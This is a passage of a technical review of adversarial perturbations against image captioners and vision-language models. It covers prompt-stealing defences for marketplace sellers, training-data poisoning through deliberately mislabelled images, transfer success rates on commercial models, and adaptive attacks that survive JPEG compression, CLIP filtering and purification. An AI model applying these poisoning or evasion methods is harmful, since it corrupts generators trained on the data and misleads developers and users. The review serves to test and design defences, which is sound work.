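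Training SPARK took about as much compute as 230,000 runs of the three-encoder attack. With five encoders, 100 steps with SPARK achieve what otherwise takes 300, and Shahgir and colleagues estimate that this saves as much compute as the training used after about 22,000 pictures. By the same arithmetic, replacing 300 steps with 50 in the three-encoder attack would take about 280,000 pictures to save that much. But they have published the trained network, so others can use it without repeating the training.

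SPARK may not work as well on showcases. It was trained on ImageNet photographs, and its success rate without further optimisation fell to 40.8 per cent for kinds of object absent from its training and 19.9 per cent for ObjectNet, a different collection of photographs. AI-generated art is probably further from ImageNet than either. SPARK was much more consistent as a starting point for PRAFAttack, adding 7 to 9 points on all three sets.

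SPARK also needs to be trained for the perturbation budget at which it will be used. When Shahgir and colleagues scaled or clipped its 16/255 perturbations to 8/255, success fell to at most 5.3 per cent, while a version trained at 8/255 reached 22.1 per cent.

### Success on commercial captioners

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 images and several commercial models. They counted an attack as successful if the captions of the perturbed and target pictures had a similarity score above 0.3. They also listed keywords for each target picture by hand and counted how many appeared in the perturbed picture's caption.

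| Captioner | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 | Success at 16/255 | All keywords present at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 11% | 46% | 78% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1% | 5% | 29% | 3% |

For comparison, Zhao, Pang and colleagues' method, which uses one encoder and no crops, succeeded on GPT-4o 2 per cent of the time at 16/255. The improvement over this is large, but the criterion for success is lenient. In Shahgir and colleagues' instructions for the same type of score, 0.3 to 0.5 means that two descriptions share a general theme but differ in content. Few captions contained every keyword, even on GPT-4o.

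The criterion is also too strict for a seller's purposes, because it requires the caption to resemble the target. Li and colleagues examined failed attempts by three earlier methods and found many vague captions, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". On Gemini 2.0, these made up between 45 and 76 per cent of the failures. A vague caption is of little use to a thief, although it may reveal that someone has altered the picture.

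Shahgir and colleagues tested newer models. They used the five-encoder PRAFAttack with SPARK as the starting point, a budget of 16/255 and 1,000 image pairs from each collection.

| Captioner | Success on ImageNet | Success on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36.8% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50.7% | 36.1% |

Perturbations computed on small public encoders can therefore still mislead recent commercial models, but the models' ranking has changed. Claude was the hardest to mislead in Li and colleagues' tests and the easiest here, while the OpenAI models ranked as harder to mislead here than in the earlier tests. Because the methods and criteria differ, this is weak evidence about whether either company's models have become more robust. Still, a seller can't rely on a company's older model as a stand-in for its current one.

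The success rates also depend on which language model scores the captions. When a different one scored the captions from the six downloadable models, the average success rate of the five-encoder PRAFAttack with a random start rose from 72.6 to 82.4 per cent on the same ImageNet pictures. Both scorers were instructed to ignore fine details and check only whether two captions describe basically the same thing.

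Shahgir and colleagues did not test the commercial models at PromptGuard's budget of 8/255. On the six downloadable captioners, halving the budget to 8/255 cut the three-encoder PRAFAttack's success rate from 61.6 to 22.5 per cent, and doubling the number of steps recovered only 2.5 percentage points. In Li and colleagues' tests, the same reduction made little difference on GPT-4o but removed most of the effect on Claude 3.5.

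A seller may not want to use 16/255. At that budget, M-Attack changed each pixel value by about 8 steps out of 255 on average, compared with about 4 at 8/255. Wu and colleagues found that an automatic measure of image quality could not pick out perturbed images even at 32/255, but buyers looking at a showcase can notice changes that a filter for training data would miss.

### Mislabelled training data

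Developers of image generators now use captioners to describe their training pictures. Wu and colleagues looked at 13 generators and found that every documented one since DALL-E 3 in 2023 relied on machine-written captions. They asked whether someone could corrupt a generator by publishing pictures that captioners mislabel. If captioners label enough pictures of statues as cats, a generator trained on them will draw statues when a user asks for a cat.

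In the first experiments, the maker had full access to the captioner. The perturbation moved the picture's features close to a target picture's, within a budget of 16/255. Wu and colleagues counted an image as mislabelled only if the caption named the target subject and not the real one, and had a higher CLIP similarity to the target picture than to the real one. This happened for 89 to 93 per cent of images in a collection of detailed photographs and 71 to 73 per cent in LAION Aesthetics. They suggest that the plain backgrounds common in LAION Aesthetics leave less room to hide a perturbation, which could also be a problem for showcases of a single object. Rewording the instruction to the captioner made almost no difference.

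Fine-tuning on just 25 mislabelled pictures per subject made Stable Diffusion 2.1 fail to draw the requested subject 58 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for an unaffected model. With 125 pictures per subject, it failed 95 per cent of the time.

Wu and colleagues used their eight-encoder perturbations against the commercial captioners. Microsoft's service mislabelled 42 per cent of the images and Google's 45 per cent. The "over 73%" in the abstract is the rate at which a generator failed to draw the requested subject after training on images that the services had already mislabelled. Someone poisoning a training set can select such images in advance, because the services charge only $0.60 and $1.50 per thousand captions. Microsoft told the researchers that the finding had no security impact.

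### Countermeasures and the adaptive reply

Someone using a captioning model can clean the pictures before captioning them, as a prompt thief can. Wu and colleagues tested this with CogVLM on the four pairs of subjects for which mislabelling had worked best. They then added a term to the objective to make the perturbation survive JPEG compression. JPEG compression normally rounds values, which blocks the gradient, so they used a smooth approximation of compression instead.

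| Countermeasure | Mislabelled, original perturbation | Mislabelled, adapted perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% |
| Gaussian blur | 11% | 42% |
| Gaussian noise | 26% | 63% |

The adaptation also helped against blur and noise, although the objective included neither. Sellers can't know which cleaning method a thief will choose, but preparing for one simple method gives some protection against others. The eight-encoder perturbations had no such preparation, but their mislabelling rates were still 70 to 83 per cent after the same three countermeasures. These rates are higher than the overall rate for unseen captioners, so they were probably measured only on images that had misled the captioner before cleaning.

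The user can also discard captions that match their picture poorly according to CLIP. At a setting that wrongly discarded 5 per cent of clean pictures, this filter caught all of the original mislabelled images. Wu and colleagues then added another term to the objective to raise the CLIP similarity between the perturbed picture and the false caption, and the filter caught only 6 per cent. PromptGuard's CLIP term achieved almost nothing, but this result shows that a perturbation can mislead a captioner and CLIP at the same time, at least with white-box access and twice PromptGuard's budget.

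Running several captioners and choosing one of their captions had mixed results. When CLIP chose the best of three captions, the adapted perturbation succeeded 99 per cent of the time, because CLIP scored the false caption highest. When the choice was largely random, it succeeded 38 per cent of the time, close to the one third expected if the perturbation had worked only on CogVLM. A thief who compares several captions with the picture by eye would avoid both problems.

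The strongest countermeasure was DiffPure, the diffusion purification method from the tests on artists' protection tools. It cut mislabelling to 1.7 per cent, even for the adapted perturbation. But it has two serious drawbacks for someone training a generator. It blurred the pictures enough to lower their average CLIP similarity to their captions from 0.31 to 0.24, which left more than a quarter of the training data below the usual cut-off of 0.2. Cleaning 50,000 pictures also took over 26 days on one GPU.

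Neither the time purification takes nor the damage it does to the picture matters much to a prompt thief. It takes about 45 seconds of GPU time per picture, less than half the time Prometheus needs for a theft. The thief has no quality cut-off to meet, and can use the caption of the purified picture for the subject and the original file for everything else. Wu and colleagues used an old purification model, and newer ones do less damage. They do not report how well the eight-encoder perturbations survive purification, so these might do better than the adapted ones.

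### What a prompt seller could gain

PromptGuard fails against ViT-Large, but its method is basic, with one BLIP encoder, one CLIP encoder, no crops and no target picture. A seller could do better with published code. The most relevant evidence is the large drop in CIDEr at the same 8/255 budget that PromptGuard uses, on a captioner that is probably BLIP.

The same success rate is less useful to a seller than to someone poisoning a training set. If a captioner mislabels 45 per cent of the poisoner's pictures, the poisoner can make up for the rest by publishing more. A seller whose showcase is among the other 55 per cent has lost the prompt. A thief can also easily check a single picture by eye, whereas developers who caption millions can't.

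The methods mostly change the main subject in the caption, which a thief can correct by hand. None of these studies measures how many modifiers a thief could still recover. The perturbations could well affect modifiers too, because many of the surrogates are CLIP encoders. Moving the showcase's CLIP embedding towards that of a picture in another style might push the wrong modifiers to the top of Prometheus's ranking.

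## Designing and testing a defence for an unknown captioner

A thief can try several captioners on the same showcase, so the measure of a defence is its result against the captioner it affects least.

### The best captioner the thief could choose

Let S(x + δ, m) measure how close the stolen prompt comes to the true one when the thief runs captioner m on the protected showcase. The SBERT score would do. For a set M of captioners, the seller wants the perturbation that solves

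minimise ( max over m in M of S(x + δ, m) ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

PromptGuard instead targets one captioner and one matcher, and ensemble methods usually optimise an average. An invented example shows the difference. The percentages are the shares of protected images from which the thief can steal the prompt using each captioner.

| | Captioner 1 | Captioner 2 | Captioner 3 | Mean | Best for the thief |
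|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 28% | 62% | 68% | 53% | 68% |
| Perturbation B | 53% | 54% | 55% | 54% | 55% |

A seller who tested only captioner 1, or who went by the mean, would choose defence A. But a thief who can choose the captioner gets at least 68 per cent against A and would do worse against B.

The thief may succeed on more than 68 per cent of images by choosing a different captioner for each one. If the three captioners succeed on the same images, running all three doesn't help. If their successes are independent, at least one works on 1 − 0.72 × 0.38 × 0.32, or 91 per cent, of the images. For B the figure is 90 per cent, so B loses nearly all its advantage. A tester should report both the best captioner's success rate and the share of images on which any captioner succeeds. The formula covers the second figure because it takes the maximum for each image separately.

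Recent work on private photographs uses both kinds of objective. *Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ImageProtector, which perturbs a photograph so that a vision-language model refuses to answer questions about it. The stated goal is to maximise the average probability of refusal over several models. By that standard, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 (average 0.63) beat 0.6 on all three models. But the loss ImageProtector minimises is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities, which is 0.84 for the uneven set and 0.51 for the even one, so the order is reversed. The logarithm penalises near-total failure on any one model, which makes this loss closer to the worst case than a plain average is.

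In *PrivMark*, Xing, Akbari and colleagues (2026) present a method meant to stop models from revealing a person's age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. They define the ideal perturbation as one that minimises the highest disclosure rate over all target models and limits how much any model's answers to harmless questions change. They call this problem intractable, partly because nobody knows which models belong in the set, and optimise against a single model instead.

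A seller could adapt a technique from *DiE-VL* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which protects photographs against image-editing models. During optimisation, it most often samples the editing instructions that the perturbation has disrupted least so far. Applied to captioners, the same rule would choose captioner m for each step with probability proportional to exp(S_m/τ), where S_m is its recent score. With scores of 0.28, 0.62 and 0.68 and τ = 0.1, the three captioners would get about 1, 35 and 64 per cent of the steps. A smaller τ brings the method closer to optimising for the worst case, and a larger one brings it closer to optimising for the average.

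M contains only captioners the seller can run, so the worst case measured on M is an optimistic estimate of the real worst case, however the seller optimises the defence.

### Averages and weakest results in practice

Two other defences have published results for several models. *Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProAda, which is meant to make a model refuse private questions about a picture while still answering harmless ones. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces CloakDiff, which redraws the picture slightly with an image generator instead of adding a bounded perturbation. For each defence, the table gives the average published result, excluding the model used to compute the defence, and the result for the model on which it worked least well.

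| Defence | Computed on | Budget | Measure | Average | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivMark | LLaVA-1.5 | 26/255 | fall in mentions of personal traits | 29% (7 models) | 6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| ProAda | BLIP-2 | 16/255 | private questions with a changed answer | 34% (3 models) | 10% (LLaVA-1.5) |
| CloakDiff | CLIP ViT-B/32 | no pixel limit | caption similarity before and after, 0 to 100 (lower is better) | 37 (9 models) | 60 (BLIP) |

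In each case the weakest result is far worse than the average, and a thief who tries several models would soon find it. The CloakDiff result is the most worrying for prompt sellers because both PromptStealer and Prometheus use BLIP as the captioner. Part of BLIP's high score may come from its short captions, since two short captions can easily share more of their wording than two long answers with the same meaning.

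ProAda changed the answers to 93 per cent of private questions on BLIP-2 itself but only 54 per cent on InstructBLIP, even though the two models usually share an encoder. Earlier untargeted perturbations transferred almost completely between them. ProAda may transfer less well because it has to leave harmless questions answerable, so it can't just destroy the embedding. Five standard techniques for improving transfer, including momentum and random changes to the input, all lowered the InstructBLIP figure, to between 39 and 51 per cent.

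CloakDiff can also hide the original picture inside the protected one, so that the owner can recover it later using only a neural network. A prompt seller should leave this feature out, because a thief who obtained the network could recover the original too, and the version without the feature protects slightly better.

### Holding out whole families

A model's name or maker is a poor guide to whether it is a fair test of transfer. DiE-VL worked on two editors, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, with the same protected images. Compared with the strongest earlier defence, it reduced how well the edited pictures followed the user's instructions by 81 and 72 per cent. But its threat model assumes editors that use the same pretrained vision-language model to read the picture. The assumption is reasonable for its purpose, but success on both editors doesn't predict success on a captioner with a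 different encoder.

A tester should therefore group captioners by image encoder, hold out each group in turn, and report the worst result. Otherwise, the tester could mistake protection that depends on a shared encoder for general protection. If a seller computes a perturbation on BLIP-2 with the EVA-CLIP encoder, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and any fine-tuned copies belong in the same group as BLIP-2. A strict tester would also include captioners that use CLIP's ViT-L/14, because EVA was trained to reproduce its features.

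A defender can also hold out captioners by date, computing the perturbation only on models released before, say, 2025 and testing it on later ones. This simulates a thief who saves the showcase and captions it later with a newer model.

### Two baselines for every captioner

A tester needs to score each captioner on the unprotected images too. Without that baseline, the tester can't tell whether a high score on protected images comes from a weak defence or a strong captioner, which is the problem with the missing ViT-Large control. A missing baseline can also make a defence look better than it is. Lu and colleagues tested whether models could infer facts about a photograph's owner. MiniGPT-4 scored 0.19 for marital status on the protected photographs, but it had scored 0.18 on the originals, so its low score isn't evidence of protection. LLaVA's score for occupation did fall, from 0.31 to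 0.07. Lu and colleagues report an average reduction of 45 per cent, though their printed scores give about 41.

The other baseline is random noise of the same size, which Xing and colleagues included in their tests of PrivMark. With PrivMark perturbations computed on LLaVA-1.5, mentions of personal traits fell by 57 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 43 per cent on InternVL3. Random noise alone caused falls of 45 and 7 per cent. PrivMark therefore added 12 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL and 36 on InternVL3, although the total fall was larger on Qwen2.5-VL. On the three commercial models they tested, all since replaced by newer ones, the gain over noise was between 3 and 7 points.

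Even this control is a little too easy to beat, because Xing and colleagues drew the noise uniformly from the range the budget allows. At 26/255, the typical change is about 15 steps, while an optimised perturbation can push many pixel values to the full 26. A stricter control would give each pixel change in the perturbation a random sign, which would keep its size exactly and destroy only the pattern.

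The noise baseline matters even more when the success criterion is loose. In their untargeted tests, Bai and colleagues count any answer that differs from the original as a success. When they rotated protected images, added noise or changed the brightness, this success rate rose to 100 per cent because the changes themselves altered the answers. Plain noise could therefore account for some or all of ProAda's 10 per cent on LLaVA-1.5.

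### Giving the attacker a reply

The test should let the attacker retrain the captioner, resize or compress the image, and purify it. Testers should try each of these countermeasures with each captioner and judge the defence by the attacker's most successful combination. This prevents them from reporting protection that an ordinary upload would remove by resizing or compressing the image.

Xing and colleagues tested compression and resizing on LLaVA-1.5.

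| Treatment of the protected image | Fall in mentions of personal traits | Direct questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Resized to 0.9 times its size | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

Mild JPEG compression, which many websites apply to every upload, removed more than a third of the refusals. Xing and colleagues treat JPEG compression at quality 50 as an attack rather than normal handling because it visibly damages the picture, though a thief who only wants a caption may not care about the damage. Xing and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises the image to undo the perturbation, which they call an open problem for defences of this kind.

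ImageProtector is even easier to remove. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about five levels on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, cut the refusal rate from over 90 per cent to almost zero. One step of DiffPure cut it to below 20 per cent and added 8 per cent to the running time. Shao and colleagues point out that these countermeasures also lower the model's accuracy on clean images, from 92 per cent to about 80. But LLaVA answered only 3 or 4 per cent of questions about protected images correctly, so an attacker would accept that loss. Retraining was the least effective countermeasure, and the model still refused about 60 per cent of the time after three rounds of adversarial training. But retraining removed most of PromptShield's effect, so a tester can't assume that the same countermeasure will work best against every defence.

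CloakDiff appears to hold up much better. Lu and colleagues report that DiffPure, reduced colour depth, compression and another cleaning method had only a marginal effect on its results against BLIP and LLaVA. An image generator made the changes, so a purifier may leave them in place as ordinary picture content. That would make redrawing more promising than noise for a showcase, if it can be made to work on BLIP. The reported countermeasures do not include retraining a captioner on CloakDiff images, which a thief could also do.

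### Enough images, and later models

To save computing time, Shao and colleagues used only ten image-question pairs to test perturbations optimised for several models at once, so each pair accounts for ten percentage points of the result. Bai and colleagues used 200 images and note that earlier studies typically used 50. Xing and colleagues used 400 and repeated the procedure seven times with different random seeds. The standard deviation between runs was at most 3.8 points, so smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

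Reporting the worst case requires more images than reporting an average, because the highest of several measured rates tends to be too high. Suppose nine captioners all have a true success rate of 50 per cent and chance affects each measurement separately. The highest measured rate would average about 65 per cent on 24 images and about 54 per cent on 400. A tester can avoid this bias by using half the images to find the most successful captioner and the other half to measure its rate.

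The tester should also keep the protected files and run them through new captioners when they are released. Xing and colleagues describe their results for commercial models as archival, because a company can change a model without changing its name. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 while it was still available, and a later version may produce different results. Each new test has to use the same protected files, because recomputing the perturbation for the later model would not show whether the existing files are still protected.

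### What the showcase has to reveal

However well a defence is designed and tested, an invisible perturbation cannot mislead a captioner that relies only on what people can see. Such a captioner would describe the picture in the same way with or without the perturbation. It could also see the content and style that the prompt produces, because a showcase must show both to buyers. A thief can already do the same by looking at the picture and typing a description, although this is slow.

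Today's captioners also respond to patterns that people don't notice. But adversarial training makes them rely less on these patterns, and developers have their own reason to use it, which is to protect their models from malicious images.

The seller's reply is that a description is not a prompt. A person can say that a picture shows a treehouse in soft light without knowing which eleven modifiers produced it. Information theory makes the reply more precise. Let p be the prompt, x the unprotected showcase file and v what a person can see in it. The uncertainty about the prompt, H(p), then splits into three parts:

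H(p) = I(p; v) + [ I(p; x) − I(p; v) ] + H(p | x)

I(p; v) is the information about the prompt that people can see in the picture. The bracketed term is the extra information that only a machine can extract from the file. H(p | x) is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains after everything has been extracted. An invisible perturbation can protect at most the bracketed part, because it must leave the visible information unchanged and H(p | x) needs no protection.

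If many modifiers contribute to H(p | x), the exact text is fairly safe without any defence. But a thief only needs a prompt that gives similar results, and a modifier that has no visible effect on any picture is worth little to a buyer. The seller's argument therefore depends most on modifiers that have little effect on the showcase but a clear effect on other subjects.

Zhao and colleagues took three showcases in each of eight styles, stole a prompt from each picture, and had GPT-4o merge each style's three prompts into one with a given subject. By the SBERT criterion, 27 per cent of the merged prompts succeeded when they came from plain BLIP captions, compared with 79 per cent when they came from Prometheus, which searches through modifiers. This suggests that knowing what the pictures showed was usually not enough to produce a successful prompt, but that the search supplied most of what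 was missing.

Better image generators may weaken the seller's reply further. Prometheus recovered prompts more accurately from marketplace showcases than from a collection of ordinary users' DALL·E prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because commercial generators follow instructions more closely and expert prompts are more specific and distinctive. If so, good prompts and good generators produce images that reveal more of the prompt, and a seller can't avoid this without making the product worse.

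### Watermarks, previews and marketplace rules

A visible watermark is the best-tested defence that doesn't require sellers to choose a surrogate. In the comparison with PromptGuard, repeated text lowered Prometheus's success rate by about 21 points, though it had very little effect on the newer PROMPTMINER. Zhao and colleagues used small text with gaps of 20 to 30 pixels between repetitions, which left the subject and style recognisable. Denser text would presumably protect images better but reduce sales, though neither study measured how a watermark affects sales.

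Sellers can easily add a watermark with PromptBase's watermark editor, without knowing anything about captioners. Zhao and colleagues made their own watermark, so their figures don't show how well the editor's watermarks work. A thief could also ask an image-editing model to remove the text before running a captioner. That would probably be easier than recovering a subject that the watermark had actually hidden.

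Visible changes still affect some models more than others. Xing and colleagues tested blurring and pixelation on photographs of people.

| Captioner | Fall in mentions of personal traits with blurring | With pixelation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| InternVL3 | 35.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.6% | 65.2% |

Checking a blurred preview only on Qwen2.5-VL would mislead a seller as badly as checking PromptGuard only on ViT-Base. LLaVA-1.5 may have been unaffected because it works from a fairly small version of every picture that already lacks fine detail.

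For the same reason, a preview probably has to be very small to help. A preview 400 pixels wide looks small to a buyer but still contains more detail than BLIP uses with its 384-pixel input, or CLIP's ViT-L/14 with its 224-pixel input. Shrinking the preview below the captioner's input size starts to remove information for both the captioner and the buyer.

The evidence for publishing fewer previews is stronger. Merging three showcases raised Prometheus's success rate from 58 to 79 per cent with the same image generator, and doubled PromptStealer's from 37.5 to 75 per cent. Some of the increase came from the researchers supplying the correct subject during merging. The merged prompts were also closer to the true text but did not make the pictures more alike. For Prometheus, the average CLIP score was 0.834 after merging, compared with 0.901 for single showcases. Still, several pictures in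 one style let a thief separate the modifiers they share from the details of each subject. A seller who shows only one picture prevents that comparison, but gives buyers less evidence that the prompt works on other subjects.

Marketplace rules apply whichever captioner the thief uses. According to Zhao and colleagues, PromptBase's terms explicitly prohibit prompt stealing. The rule costs sellers nothing, but the marketplace can't enforce it against someone who steals a prompt for private use, and it is hard to enforce against resale because a stolen prompt is rarely a word-for-word copy. The marketplace can detect resale more easily than a seller can because it holds the text of every prompt it sells. It could compare each new listing with the existing ones using a measure such as SBERT and have a person check close matches. This would catch only thieves who resell on the same site, and it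 would sometimes flag sellers who came up with similar wording on their own.
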